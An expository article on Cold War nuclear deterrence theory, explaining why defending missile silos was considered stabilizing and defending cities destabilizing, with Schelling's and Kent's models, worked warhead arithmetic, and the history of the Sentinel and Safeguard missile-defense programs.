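# Defending retaliatory forces versus defending populations as a test of stabilizing defense

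## How nuclear deterrence depends on surviving a first strike

Nuclear deterrence is the effort to prevent an attack by threatening a nuclear reply. During the Cold War, many American strategists drew from it the counterintuitive rule that protecting missile silos and command posts makes nuclear war less likely, while protecting cities makes it more likely. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union turned part of that rule into law with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted where each could place defenses against missiles. The reasoning behind the rule, most of which American analysts and officials worked out between 1958 and 1967, starts from the question of which weapons would still work after an attack.

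Strategists normally use "first strike" to mean an attack that eliminates the other side's nuclear forces so that the victim cannot retaliate. The term could also mean simply using nuclear weapons before the other side does, as Robert McNamara (1967) noted in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as US Secretary of Defense. The nuclear weapons that the victim could still deliver after an attack are its retaliatory force, or second-strike force, and an attacker has to fear only those weapons.

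In the 1950s many commentators argued that neither side would start a war because both had hydrogen bombs and both would be ruined, without considering whether those weapons would survive a first strike. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) criticized a version of this argument by the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads would be insane to attack an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter estimated that even if the ten bombers were at separate bases, in shelters able to withstand anything outside the lip of the bomb crater, each would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. The public record also showed that American bombers each flew about 31 hours a month, or four percent of the time, although a third of them were popularly believed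 to be airborne and ready at any moment.

Wohlstetter listed surviving an attack as only one of six requirements for a retaliatory force. The force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order from leaders still able to give one, reach enemy territory, get past enemy fighters and interceptors, and destroy its targets despite any civil defense sheltering or evacuation. A force that fails at any one of these cannot retaliate effectively.

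An arsenal that cannot survive a first strike undermines deterrence, because it gives both sides a reason to strike first. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Thomas Schelling (1980) reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a ten percent chance of surviving. The owner of the 2,000 would lose nearly all of them by waiting to be attacked, and so has a strong incentive to launch on ambiguous warning. The opponent can see this and has an incentive to strike even earlier. Schelling compared the situation to a gunfight in the Old West, where either man could kill the other but only the one who drew first was likely to live. If both were sure of surviving long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain much by drawing first.

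### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling 1958), a RAND paper that later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, analyzes the pressure to strike first. In its example, a homeowner goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But whoever shoots first has the advantage, so each has a reason to shoot if he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other has this reason too. The homeowner may therefore shoot because he fears that the burglar fears him, even if neither ever wanted a fight.

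To test whether this spiral could trap rational players, Schelling assigned a payoff to each outcome. Each side gets 1 if there is no war and 0 if both attack at once. If only one side attacks, it gets 0.5 and the other gets −0.5. Peace is the best outcome for both, so with these payoffs alone neither would attack. Schelling then gave each side some probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, misjudgment or accident. If that probability is 0.2 for both sides, holding fire has an expected payoff of 0.64, against 0.4 for striking. If it is 0.8, the expected payoff is only 0.04 for holding fire and 0.1 for striking, so both strike.

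If a successful surprise attack has a payoff of *h* and suffering one has a payoff of −*h*, a side should hold fire as long as the probability that its opponent attacks irrationally is below 1 − *h*, which is 0.5 in the example. Survivable weapons lower *h*, which raises this threshold. If *h* were only 0.1, striking first would make sense only if the opponent were more than 90 percent likely to attack irrationally.

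Schelling acknowledged that this model does not quite produce the burglar's spiral. Either the basic danger is large enough to make one side attack, in which case both do, or the players' worries about each other's worries add nothing. The spiral does appear once decisions depend on an imperfect warning system. Such a system can miss a real attack or report a false one, and a government that sets its alarm to miss fewer attacks will act on more false alarms. That makes it more dangerous to its opponent, which then has reason to make its own alarm more sensitive, and so on. Both would be safer with less sensitive settings, but neither can observe how long the other will wait to be sure, so an agreement to use them would be hard to enforce. Schelling suggested that the two sides work instead on things they can observe, such as better warning equipment and forces unsuited to surprise attack.

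This model has two players and one kind of weapon. Joshua Pollack (2017), an analyst at the Middlebury Institute, counts at least five hostile nuclear pairs today, including India and Pakistan, and argues that conventional missiles and satellites now add further complications. The basic mechanism holds despite these complications, though a defense that calms one pair may alarm another.

### Two kinds of stability

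Strategists use "stability" for two easily confused conditions. Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by striking first, even when it expects war. Arms-race stability exists when neither side needs to build more weapons to keep its retaliation secure. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), "strategic stability" has never had a single agreed definition, but Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense at the New START arms-reduction talks, described its narrowest meaning as the two conditions together.

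Neither condition is the same as having few weapons. In one of Schelling's examples a country needs 100 missiles left over to punish an attacker, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground:

| Defender's missiles | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker must fire |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | just over half | just over 200 |
| 400 | over three-quarters | more than 800 |
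| 800 | over seven-eighths | more than 2,400 |

Starting from 200 missiles each, a small lead would be enough to threaten the other side's retaliation, but starting from 800 each, the attacker would need three times as many as its victim. A higher treaty limit might therefore make a crisis more stable. Schelling called the calculation greatly simplified and did not present it as an argument for arms races. It also assumes one warhead per missile, which stopped being true within a decade.

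Defending retaliatory forces can make a first strike less attractive but also encourage an arms buildup. In 1969 President Nixon decided to deploy Safeguard, a missile-defense system whose main purpose was to protect some American missile silos, bomber bases and the command center in Washington from a Soviet first strike. Making those forces harder to destroy would improve crisis stability by reducing what the Soviet Union could gain from striking first. But the National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* recounts that scientists who opposed Safeguard argued that such systems would make each side less certain its own retaliation could get through, leading both to build more offensive weapons. They expected this buildup even if the defense worked badly, because planners would have to allow for the possibility that it worked well.

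### Hiding, hardening, intercepting and launching early

By 1967 the United States had three kinds of long-range nuclear force. In his speech, McNamara counted 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 41 Polaris submarines with 656 missile launchers, and about 600 long-range bombers, roughly 40 percent of them on high alert. Minuteman was an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that carries its warhead through space to another continent. Each Minuteman stood in a silo, an underground concrete shaft. The missiles in their silos and the submarines illustrate the two main forms of passive defense, or protection without shooting at the attacking weapons.

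Submarines can hide their missiles from the enemy, so a country does not have to launch them early to avoid losing them. Schelling concluded that Americans should welcome safe Soviet submarines too, because a Soviet government confident that it could retaliate would have less reason to attack out of fear. He thought the US Navy had to search hard for ways to detect submarines, if only to learn how to protect its own, but should hope the search failed.

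Silos resist blast, so an attacker needs accuracy. A miss of two or three miles matters little against a large city but a great deal against a missile under reinforced concrete. Putting missiles in hardened silos was cheaper than putting them on submarines as long as attacks stayed small. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written for the fiscal 1968 budget, McNamara compared ten-year costs per thousand pounds of missile payload. Before any attack, the silo-based Minuteman II cost $4.5 million and the submarine-based Polaris cost $14.2 million. When he counted only payload that was reliable and would survive a heavy Soviet attack, Minuteman II cost $62 million. Polaris cost $31.8 million on that basis, whether the attack was light or heavy.

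The multiple-warhead missile, or MIRV (for "multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle"), threatened to make heavy attacks practical because it releases several warheads toward separate targets. In the worst case that McNamara thought worth planning for, though he considered it unlikely, the Soviet Union would have 150 large SS-9 missiles by 1973, each with six accurate warheads. Those 900 warheads could be aimed at 1,000 Minuteman silos. MIRVs also overturn the result of the missile duel above, since 400 missiles with six warheads each carry the 2,400 warheads needed against 800 single-warhead missiles.

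Interception, or active defense, uses radars to track incoming warheads and guide interceptor missiles to destroy them. Safeguard's long-range perimeter acquisition radar was to detect warheads while they were still several thousand miles from their targets, and its missile site radar was to take over tracking and direct the interceptors. Both types of interceptor carried nuclear warheads. Spartan had a range of several hundred kilometers and was to destroy warheads above the atmosphere, which made it suitable for area defense, the protection of a whole region or country. Sprint had a range of 40 km and accelerated very quickly. It was to wait until the atmosphere had stripped away decoys and chaff (clouds of radar-reflecting material), then intercept at low altitude.

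Protecting a missile silo, a form of point defense, is much easier than protecting a city. According to the National Academies, the defended area is tiny, so interceptors can wait until the last moment, and some failures are tolerable because each silo is worth little by itself. A defense that stops half the warheads aimed at a field of silos may leave plenty of missiles for retaliation, but a city defended equally well would still be ruined by an attack of only two warheads.

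The fourth method is to launch the missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land, so that the attacker hits empty silos. American planners called this launch on warning or launch under attack. It was one of nine proposals that the Congressional Research Service (1981) reviewed when Congress was debating how to base a new ICBM, the MX. The others included interceptors, small submarines and a "shell game" of many shelters.

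Launch under attack can discourage a first strike without a single new silo or interceptor. The risk, as Pollack notes, is that a false warning could start a nuclear war. This is the clearest case of Schelling's warning-system problem, because there is very little time to discover the error. The equipment has gone wrong before. A U.S. Senate report examined the causes of two incidents in the American missile warning system in a single week of June 1980. Records published by the National Security Archive (2019) include criticism of the option from inside government, including by the White House adviser William Odom, but successive administrations kept it. Launch under attack gives up much of the ability to wait that Schelling wanted in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a magazine article in which he called for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

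### Assured destruction

McNamara's Pentagon judged how much of the retaliatory force had to survive by a standard it called assured destruction. McNamara defined this in a 1967 speech as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, or combination of aggressors, even after a surprise first strike. The United States had to have this ability even under pessimistic assumptions, and the opponent had to believe that it had both the weapons and the will to use them.

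To put a number on "unacceptable" damage, McNamara's staff set the goal in November 1963 at destroying 150 Soviet cities, 30 percent of the population and half of industrial capacity, along with the Soviet government and its military controls, according to the *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, a budget document. The population share later came down to 20 to 25 percent. The State Department's *Editorial Note*, which draws on a book by two former Pentagon analysts, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, gives estimates that 100 one-megaton warheads delivered would kill about 15 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 59 percent of industry, and that 200 would raise those figures only to 21 and 72 percent. Beyond that, additional warheads would add less and less damage. Enthoven and Smith described the threshold as a judgment by the Secretary of Defense, which the President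 and Congress accepted. No one had evidence of how much loss would deter a Soviet leader.

The number gave planners a way to judge when they had enough weapons. McNamara said that American alert forces carried more than 2,200 weapons and that delivering 400 of them would kill over a third of the Soviet population. Forces beyond the requirement counted instead as damage limitation, which covers any measure that reduces the harm a state would suffer in a nuclear war, such as interception, shelters or strikes on enemy weapons before launch.

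Assured destruction and damage limitation conflict when both sides pursue them, because American damage limitation reduces Soviet assured destruction. In a memorandum to Johnson, McNamara acknowledged that the Soviets seemed to see American forces as a potential first-strike threat, just as Americans saw theirs, and he interpreted their new dispersed silos as a response. The United States likewise reacted when the Soviet Union began building interceptors around Moscow. McNamara responded by putting MIRVs on American missiles so that enough warheads would get through however well the Moscow system worked.

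## The test and its arithmetic

The interceptors around Moscow protected a city, and the United States responded by adding warheads. Interceptors guarding only Soviet missile silos would have given McNamara much less reason to respond, because they would not have stopped American warheads aimed at Soviet cities. Strategists turned this contrast into a test of whether a defense makes nuclear war less likely, and have used two versions of it.

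Under the test by target, a defense is stabilizing if it protects retaliatory forces or their command, and destabilizing if it protects the population. Under the test by effect, a defense is stabilizing if it protects the defender's ability to retaliate without reducing the opponent's.

The test by target is easier to apply, because negotiators can write a treaty that limits where interceptors are placed. The test by effect requires an estimate of how many weapons each side could deliver after a first strike, with and without the defense. But it is more basic, because protecting a silo matters only for its effect on retaliation. The two tests can give different results when one system covers both silos and cities, or when a city defense is too small to matter against a large arsenal.

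Many writers use both versions of the test at once. In *Putin and Missile Defense Malaise*, Cimbala and Lowther (2020) contrast defenses that protect retaliatory forces from a first strike with defenses that protect populations from retaliation. They start with what the interceptors protect and conclude with a claim about their effect, that silo defenses would never threaten another state's second strike.

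### Where strategists set it out

No one person invented the test, and historians still disagree about how Wohlstetter, Schelling and the early nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie influenced one another. Schelling came close to the test by effect in *The Strategy of Conflict*, where he extended his argument about safe Soviet submarines to Soviet forces in general. In *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who later worked at RAND, quotes Schelling's warning that if the enemy has to fear for his forces, "we have to worry about it too". Kent built much of the arithmetic that analysts use to apply this idea.

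Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, observed that thinking about arms control had changed within a year or so, largely because attention had turned to preventing surprise attack. He concluded that a country could improve its own military position by cooperating with its enemy, since both gain when neither can disarm the other. He and Morton Halperin developed this approach in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961).

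By the early 1980s the idea had reached official documents. Payne (2021), in *Redefining "Stability" for the New Post-Cold War Era*, cites statements by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that the Soviet Union would enhance stability by deploying nuclear forces the United States could not counter. Payne considers the Cold War rule obsolete. By his account, it classed as destabilizing missile defenses, civil-defense shelters, and offensive weapons accurate, fast and powerful enough to destroy the other side's forces on the ground.

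Some US officials did not accept that Americans were better off when Soviet weapons were harder to destroy. Kent recalls that around 1985 an interagency group criticized his and Edward Warner's arms-control plan because it "allowed, and even encouraged" the Soviet Union to make its forces less vulnerable. The group removed the criticism only after he protested.

### The premises

The test rests on four premises:

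1. What deters a government from striking first is the retaliation it expects afterward.
2. Protecting a country's weapons and command increases the retaliation it can deliver.
3. Protecting a country's people and industry reduces the retaliation its opponent can deliver.
4. A government that fears losing its ability to retaliate will build more weapons or prepare to launch them sooner.

The case for defending silos rests on little more than the claims that the threat of retaliation deters attack and that protecting weapons preserves that threat. The case against defending cities also depends on the claim about how a frightened opponent behaves, because a city defense endangers its owner only through the opponent's reaction. Without that reaction, the defense would simply benefit its owner, who would suffer less in a war.

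The premises also treat retaliation as an attack on cities and industry, though American war plans covered much more. Chrzanowski's *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability* (1991) reproduces a list of over 6,000 Soviet installations that three other analysts had compiled from open sources as possible targets. About 1,500 of them were missile silos and launch-control facilities. A Soviet silo defense would have weakened an American retaliation against that list, so it fails a strict reading of the test by effect. It passes if only retaliation against cities and industry matters for deterrence.

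### A worked example

Suppose two countries each have 200 silos, and each silo holds a missile with five warheads, for a total of 1,000 warheads per side. Neither country has submarines or bombers. One side attacks by sending two warheads at each enemy silo, and each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying its target. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. About 8 silos survive, with 40 warheads. The attacker has used 400 warheads and still has 600.

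Suppose the victim now has 100 interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of stopping one warhead. It secretly chooses 50 silos and assigns two interceptors to each, one for each incoming warhead. A warhead aimed at a guarded silo must now get past an interceptor, so its chance of destroying the silo falls to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Each guarded silo survives both warheads with a probability of 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.58, so about 29 of the 50 survive. Of the 150 unguarded silos, 6 survive because both warheads aimed at them fail. In total, about 35 silos and 174 warheads survive, more than four times as many as before.

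This tactic, called preferential defense, concentrates interceptors on a few sites that the attacker cannot identify in advance. If the victim had placed one interceptor at each of 100 silos, only about 19 silos and 96 warheads would have survived. Secrecy also matters because an attacker who knew which 50 silos had interceptors could send four warheads at each of them and two at each of the others, using 500 warheads to cut the number surviving to about 36. Without that knowledge, the attacker would have to send three warheads at every silo, or 600 in all, to do about as well.

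Cimbala and Lowther call this effect raising the "attack price" of a silo, and suggest that even simple interceptors might raise it from two warheads to four or more. Several participants in a 1979 Harvard symposium, published as the Center for Science and International Affairs' *U.S. Arms Control Objectives and the Implications for Ballistic Missile Defense* (1980), thought that interceptors might soon cost less than the extra warheads needed to overwhelm them. The defender's cost advantage would be greatest for preferential defense of missiles that moved among many shelters, as in the "shell game" proposed for the MX.

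Now suppose the victim has no interceptors and the attacker has 100 defending its cities. Against an attack with all 1,000 warheads, they would stop about 70, or 7 percent, and 930 would land, so they offer almost no protection against a surprise attack. But if the attacker strikes first, only 40 warheads come back. It can then fire two interceptors at half of them and three at the other half, which stops about 94 percent and lets only about 2 through.

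Analysts call this smaller, less coordinated strike a ragged or weakened retaliation. A full attack can begin by destroying the defender's radars, which the Harvard participants still thought would be very hard for a defense to survive. A country with 40 warheads left is also weaker in this respect, because it has few to spare for radars.

If the victim defends its silos and the attacker defends its cities, 174 of the victim's warheads survive, the attacker's interceptors stop about 70 of them, and about 104 get through.

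| Defenses | Victim's surviving warheads | Warheads that reach the attacker's cities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Victim defends silos | 174 | 174 |
| Attacker defends cities | 40 | 2 |
| Both | 174 | 104 |

The attacker also has to consider what happens if it waits and the other side strikes first. With no defenses, a side receives 40 warheads on its cities if it strikes first and as many as 600 if it strikes second. If both sides defend their cities, those figures fall to about 2 and 530. City defenses therefore cut the first striker's losses by 94 percent and the second striker's by 12 percent. If both sides defend silos instead, the figures are 174 and 600, and striking first does much less to protect a side's cities.

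Whether any of these retaliations would deter an attack depends on how much damage the attacker would find unacceptable. By the estimates in Enthoven and Smith's book, even 174 one-megaton warheads would have killed slightly fewer people than McNamara's eventual standard for assured destruction required. The silo defense in this example greatly improves the force but still leaves it too small by that standard.

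### The first-strike stability index

Counting the warheads that would survive a first strike shows how much each side could retaliate, but it does not combine the two sides' incentives to strike first into one measure. Kent and his RAND colleague David Thaler developed such a measure in *First-Strike Stability* (1989). Kent had long objected that the usual account of deterrence compared the cost of starting a war with the cost of peace. He thought leaders in a crisis would instead compare the cost of going first with the cost of waiting, which is the cost of going second multiplied by the probability that the other side attacks.

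The calculation begins with the attacker's best use of its weapons. In Kent's method, the attacker hits the most rewarding military targets first, starting with submarines in port and bombers on the ground. It then attacks missiles in silos. Searching the areas where submarines patrol comes last, because it uses many weapons to destroy few. The attacker stops when another warhead spent on enemy forces no longer reduces its own losses much. Kent then estimated how much of each country's "value" the remaining weapons could destroy, counting population, war-supporting industry, leadership and some military forces. The cost of a nuclear war to one side is

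C = D(own) + 0.3 × [1 − D(enemy)]

where D is the share of a country's value that the war destroys. The second term counts the damage a side fails to inflict on its enemy. Kent weighted it at 0.3 on the assumption that leaders would care more about limiting their own losses, and he noted that other weights would work equally well in the formula. If C₁ is the cost of striking first and C₂ the cost of striking second, the index is

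(C₁/C₂ for the United States) × (C₁/C₂ for the Soviet Union)

An index of 1 means neither side can reduce its costs by striking first, while an index near 0 means at least one side can avoid nearly all the costs of war by doing so.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two countries are identical and whichever strikes first loses 30 percent of its value and destroys 80 percent of the other's. The cost of striking first is then 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.36, and the cost of striking second is 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 1.01. The ratio of the first cost to the second is about 0.36 for each country, and the index is about 0.13. If both countries make their forces harder to destroy, so that the side striking first loses 70 percent instead of 30, the costs become 0.76 and 0.89 and the index rises to about 0.73. The attacker now fares worse, and neither country has much reason to strike before the other.

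Kent used the index mainly to compare alternative forces and did not think its absolute value meant much. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) examined offensive forces alone before adding missile defenses, and found no undue instability. Like Schelling, Kent and his coauthors found that cutting arsenals could reduce stability, because the types of weapons and their basing mattered more than the totals. Kent later noted a finding that the team had chosen not to emphasize. If each country knew that the other had hidden some missiles in violation of a treaty, but not where, those missiles would be safe from attack and therefore stabilizing.

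### What happens as defenses grow

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to develop defenses that could stop Soviet missiles before they reached American or allied soil. Some supporters argued that such defenses would make the nuclear balance more stable. Kent and DeValk's *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival* (1986) examined what would happen while the defenses were still incomplete.

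They measured each country's defense by the number of incoming warheads it could stop. A country had "assured survival" if it could stop every missile warhead the other side owned. It had "conditional survival" if it could stop the warheads the other side had left after being struck first, but not a full attack. Conditional survival is the danger in the worked example on a larger scale, because such a country survives only by striking first.

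Their notional figures show how equal defenses can produce this condition on one side only. Each country can stop 3,800 warheads. The Soviet Union has 5,000 warheads accurate enough to attack 1,000 American silos, or five for each silo. About 1,200 get through, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying its silo, leaving roughly 40 percent of the silos intact. The United States is left with 800 warheads in silos and 3,000 on submarines at sea. The Soviet defense can stop all 3,800, so no missile warhead lands. If the United States strikes first, the Soviet defense stops all 1,500 American silo-killing warheads. All 7,000 Soviet warheads remain, and 3,200 of them get past the American defense.

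When Kent and Thaler applied their index to the forces of about 1989, they found that stability was fairly high with no defenses and fell as both sides built them. The low point, which Kent called a "sinkhole", came when the United States could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 2,000 to 5,000. Stability rose again when both sides could stop nearly everything. Kent recalls showing a chart of these results to a senior SDI official, who pointed near the lowest point and said that was where they wanted to be.

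The index was also fairly high when only one side had a very strong defense. The defended country would suffer little and the undefended country would suffer severely whichever struck first, so neither had much to gain by attacking early. Under the test by effect, that defense is destabilizing because it removes the other side's ability to retaliate. The index measures only how much the order of attack matters, so it can be high even when one country is vulnerable and unable to retaliate, which would give that country a strong reason to build more weapons. Kent and his colleagues concluded that only two conditions offered both first-strike stability and arms-race stability: either both countries could destroy each other after any attack, or both could stop nearly every incoming weapon.

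Kent and DeValk found that the two countries could in principle follow a safe path between those conditions if their missiles and defenses could both survive attack. Vulnerable defenses, or new weapons that could destroy silos without better protection for the silos, would make a stable transition less likely. Kent adds that with the forces of the 1980s, the United States would have had to build defenses at nearly twice the Soviet rate to keep the Soviet Union from reaching conditional survival.

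Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that a nationwide defense by either superpower, in competition with the other's missiles, would generally erode first-strike stability. They allowed that a smaller defense, able to handle an accidental launch or an attack by a third country, might not. The first planned phase of SDI seemed to exceed that size. If such a smaller defense is possible, the test by effect permits some population defense that the test by target forbids.

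A similar model in the Los Alamos National Laboratory report *Crisis stability indices for adaptive two-layer defenses* distinguishes interceptors that reduce an attack early in its flight, whatever its targets, from those that can choose which sites to save. In the model, using the second kind to protect forces not on alert affected stability more than defending all sites alike, and a suitable mix of the two could minimize the effect. Dean Wilkening and Kenneth Watman published a parallel RAND study, *Strategic Defenses and First-Strike Stability*, in 1986. Chrzanowski, who worked on such models at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, thought the field's detailed results, including those of Kent and Wilkening, mattered less than its rather obvious lesson that stability requires forces that can survive an attack.

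### The assumptions behind the numbers

The largest assumption in the worked example is that neither country has weapons the other cannot find. Suppose the victim also has 100 warheads on hidden submarines. It can then retaliate with 140 warheads instead of 40. The 100 interceptors over the attacker's cities stop about 70, so about 70 land instead of 2. With 500 warheads at sea, about 470 would land. A city defense that is dangerous against a country that relies on silos can therefore be nearly irrelevant if that country has many submarines.

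Bombers have a similar effect in the RAND models, because defenses against ballistic missiles do not stop them. Because the Soviet bomber force was small and kept few aircraft on alert, the sinkhole was deeper where American defenses were strong. Kent and Thaler considered effective bombers on both sides critical to any safe move toward reliance on defenses.

The results also depend on what the victim does when it detects the attack. In the worked example, it waits and loses most of its missiles. If it launched on warning, the attacker could face all 1,000 warheads. Chrzanowski listed prompt launch among the assumptions every such study has to make, along with the share of forces on alert and the number of targets retaliation must cover. He thought the models were more useful for exposing these assumptions than for declaring a particular arsenal sufficient.

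Interceptor performance matters less for silos than for cities. If each interceptor in the example had only a 0.3 chance of success, the silo defense would still nearly double the surviving warheads, from 40 to about 78. The city defense would let through about 17 of the 40 retaliating warheads, which would be a disaster for a country that struck first because it expected only 2 to get through. These figures hold only if interceptors fail independently. If one radar guides them all, its failure could make the whole defense useless.

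These calculations cover only part of a crisis. Kent distinguished first-strike stability, which depends only on the two sides' forces and their readiness, from crisis stability, which also involves stress, bad information and misjudged intentions. He did not think anyone could quantify crisis stability. He also warned that first-strike stability conflicts with other goals. Damage limitation lowers the index almost by definition. American promises to defend allies in Europe relied partly on Soviet fear that an invasion would escalate beyond anyone's control, and forces that remove the pressure to strike first may also reduce that fear.

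## Defending missile silos

Defending missiles in their silos is the most direct way to increase the number of warheads that survive a first strike. The United States began building such a defense in 1969, opened a single site in 1975 and closed it within months. Many of the system's opponents doubted that it could protect silos, or that the country needed it, but did not object to silo defense in principle.

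### Why a silo is easier to defend than a city

Because a silo is small and hardened, its defender can wait until the atmosphere has stripped away the decoys, and can ignore any warhead that will miss. Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, notes that the United States had about 200 major urban areas, far too many to surround with short-range Sprint interceptors. A defense of cities had to rely on Spartan interceptors, which intercepted warheads while their decoys still traveled with them.

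President Nixon relied on the other advantage of silo defense, its tolerance of failure, when he announced Safeguard in March 1969. He said that even a heavy defense of cities would leave 30 to 40 million Americans dead after a Soviet attack, but that a defense of the deterrent "need not be perfect" (White House, *Press Conference No. 4 of the President of the United States*, 1969).

Silos are easier to defend than other retaliatory forces, largely because they have concrete protection that the others lack. The physicist Herbert York, a former head of Pentagon research, told senators in *Dr. York's statement to Armed Services Committee* (1971) that bombers on the ground are harder to defend than silos because explosions at very high altitude can wreck them. Defending bomber bases is as stabilizing as defending silos if the test is what a defense protects, but interceptors can wait until the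 last moment only when they are defending silos.

### From Sentinel to Safeguard

Safeguard grew out of a plan to defend cities. In June 1967 China tested its first hydrogen bomb, and President Johnson feared that Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap" in the 1968 election. McNamara still thought a heavy defense against the Soviet Union futile and counterproductive, but in September he gave way and announced Sentinel, a light defense against the small, simple missile force that China might build. By Spinardi's count, ten of its fifteen sites were in major urban areas and four were at air bases that housed retaliatory forces. Residents objected to nuclear interceptors in their neighborhoods, and critics called the sites "megaton magnets" that would draw Soviet fire.

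Nixon's Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, halted Sentinel in February 1969. The Pentagon then considered four options: a defense of cities against the Soviet Union, Sentinel as planned, a modified Sentinel, or no defense. It recommended the modified version, which became Safeguard. In *Modified Sentinel System*, a memorandum he wrote as Nixon's national security adviser, Kissinger (1969) warned the President that people with incompatible aims had united behind this choice. Some wanted to protect the deterrent and thought that any further protection of cities would set off an arms race. Others regarded the system as a first step toward limiting the damage from a Soviet attack and expected to propose city defenses later.

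Kissinger also reported that none of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to install a significant defense of Minuteman yet, but that they wanted the option. The argument for the option was that it insured against two unlikely events happening together. Soviet MIRVs would have to become numerous and accurate enough to destroy Minuteman by 1976, and American bombers and submarines would have to become vulnerable or fail to work. Pentagon calculations showed that interceptors were the cheapest way to make sure 300 Minuteman missiles survived, cheaper than moving the missiles into silos cut from hard rock. Kissinger added that officials disagreed widely about the costs.

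Nixon gave Safeguard three objectives: to protect land-based retaliatory forces from a Soviet attack, to defend the population against the kind of attack China could mount within a decade, and to stop accidental launches. The full plan had twelve sites, four of them in Minuteman fields. Nixon moved the sites away from major cities and rejected a heavy city defense partly because it might look like preparation for a first strike. He also rejected adding offensive missiles, which he thought would provoke the Soviet Union more.

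Safeguard had a new stated purpose but used the same radars and interceptors as Sentinel, and Kissinger told Nixon that the two would protect Minuteman about equally well. Its area defense also raised a problem under the test by effect. In *Safeguard and National Priorities* (1969), Senator Edmund Muskie argued that a defense able to stop a small Chinese attack could also stop a weakened Soviet retaliation. He thought Safeguard would be better at this than at protecting silos from a full attack, and that Soviet planners would notice because the United States was also putting MIRVs on its missiles.

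Muskie's fear could have come true only if an American first strike had destroyed nearly all Soviet missiles. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum on the Safeguard System* (1970) estimated that the complete twelve-site system could defend against about 100 Chinese warheads. The Soviet Union already had more than a thousand land-based missiles deployed or under construction, along with a growing submarine fleet. Still, the area defense was the part of Safeguard that could have weakened Soviet retaliation, and Nixon was more attached to it than the Pentagon was.

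In March 1969 a White House adviser estimated that even a modified system would lose in the Senate by 58 votes to 42. Nixon lobbied heavily, and on August 6 the Senate split 50 to 50 on the key vote, with Vice President Spiro Agnew breaking the tie in Safeguard's favor. Congress then funded two sites, both in Minuteman fields, near Grand Forks in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana.

### How many missiles would survive

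The scientists who testified for and against Safeguard often answered different questions. *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice* (Doty, 1972) describes supporters as concentrating on whether Minuteman was in danger and opponents on whether Safeguard would help. The most famous dispute was only about the danger. Wohlstetter told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 1969 that a plausible Soviet force could destroy about 95 percent of an undefended Minuteman force by 1976 or 1977. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon scientist who opposed Safeguard, calculated that about a quarter of the missiles would survive.

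Both men estimated the effects of an attack by the 420 to 500 large SS-9 missiles that American officials thought the Soviet Union might have in 1975. Their results differed because they made different assumptions about the number and power of the warheads, the hardness of the silos and the attacker's tactics. One disputed tactic was reprogramming, in which the attacker learns which of its missiles have failed and quickly retargets others to replace them.

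In a simplified calculation, the number of missiles that survive an attack depends heavily on whether the attacker can replace missiles that fail. Suppose the attacker fires 500 missiles with three warheads each at 1,000 silos, one missile in five fails, and each warhead that arrives has a 95 percent chance of destroying its silo. If the attacker can replace failures, its 1,200 working warheads cover every silo once and 200 of them twice, and about 40 of the defender's missiles survive. If it cannot, it has to assign all 1,500 warheads in advance, two to half the silos and one to the rest. About 150 missiles then survive, nearly four times as many.

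Wohlstetter said methods of reprogramming were well known. Rathjens replied that he knew of no evidence that the Soviet Union used them, and did not believe the United States did. Doty thought the tactic unrealistic because the attacker would have to choose standby missiles and switch their targeting instructions within seconds, and would need extensive practice firing large salvos before trusting it.

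In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, of which he was a member, to examine his opponents' professional conduct. Its committee published a report in September 1971 that praised his calculations and severely criticized Rathjens for errors and biased assumptions. Five of the twelve members of the society's council objected that the society was acting like a court. None of the six people the committee found at fault belonged to the society, and at least one of them, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, did not know about the investigation until he received the report.

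Doty's more important criticism was that the committee hardly examined whether Safeguard would work. Assuming a force of about 500 SS-9s also made the best possible case for it. Against a much smaller force, plenty of missiles would survive without any defense, and a much larger force would overwhelm the interceptors. Soviet leaders could therefore defeat Safeguard by waiting until they had more warheads. Doty sympathized with the opponents, but the Pentagon's own estimates of January 1970 support him. With four sites in Minuteman fields, officials expected 200 to 300 missiles to survive an attack by 1,000 to 1,400 warheads. An attack by 2,000 would overwhelm the defense, though overcoming it would still use up 300 to 400 warheads that could otherwise have hit cities.

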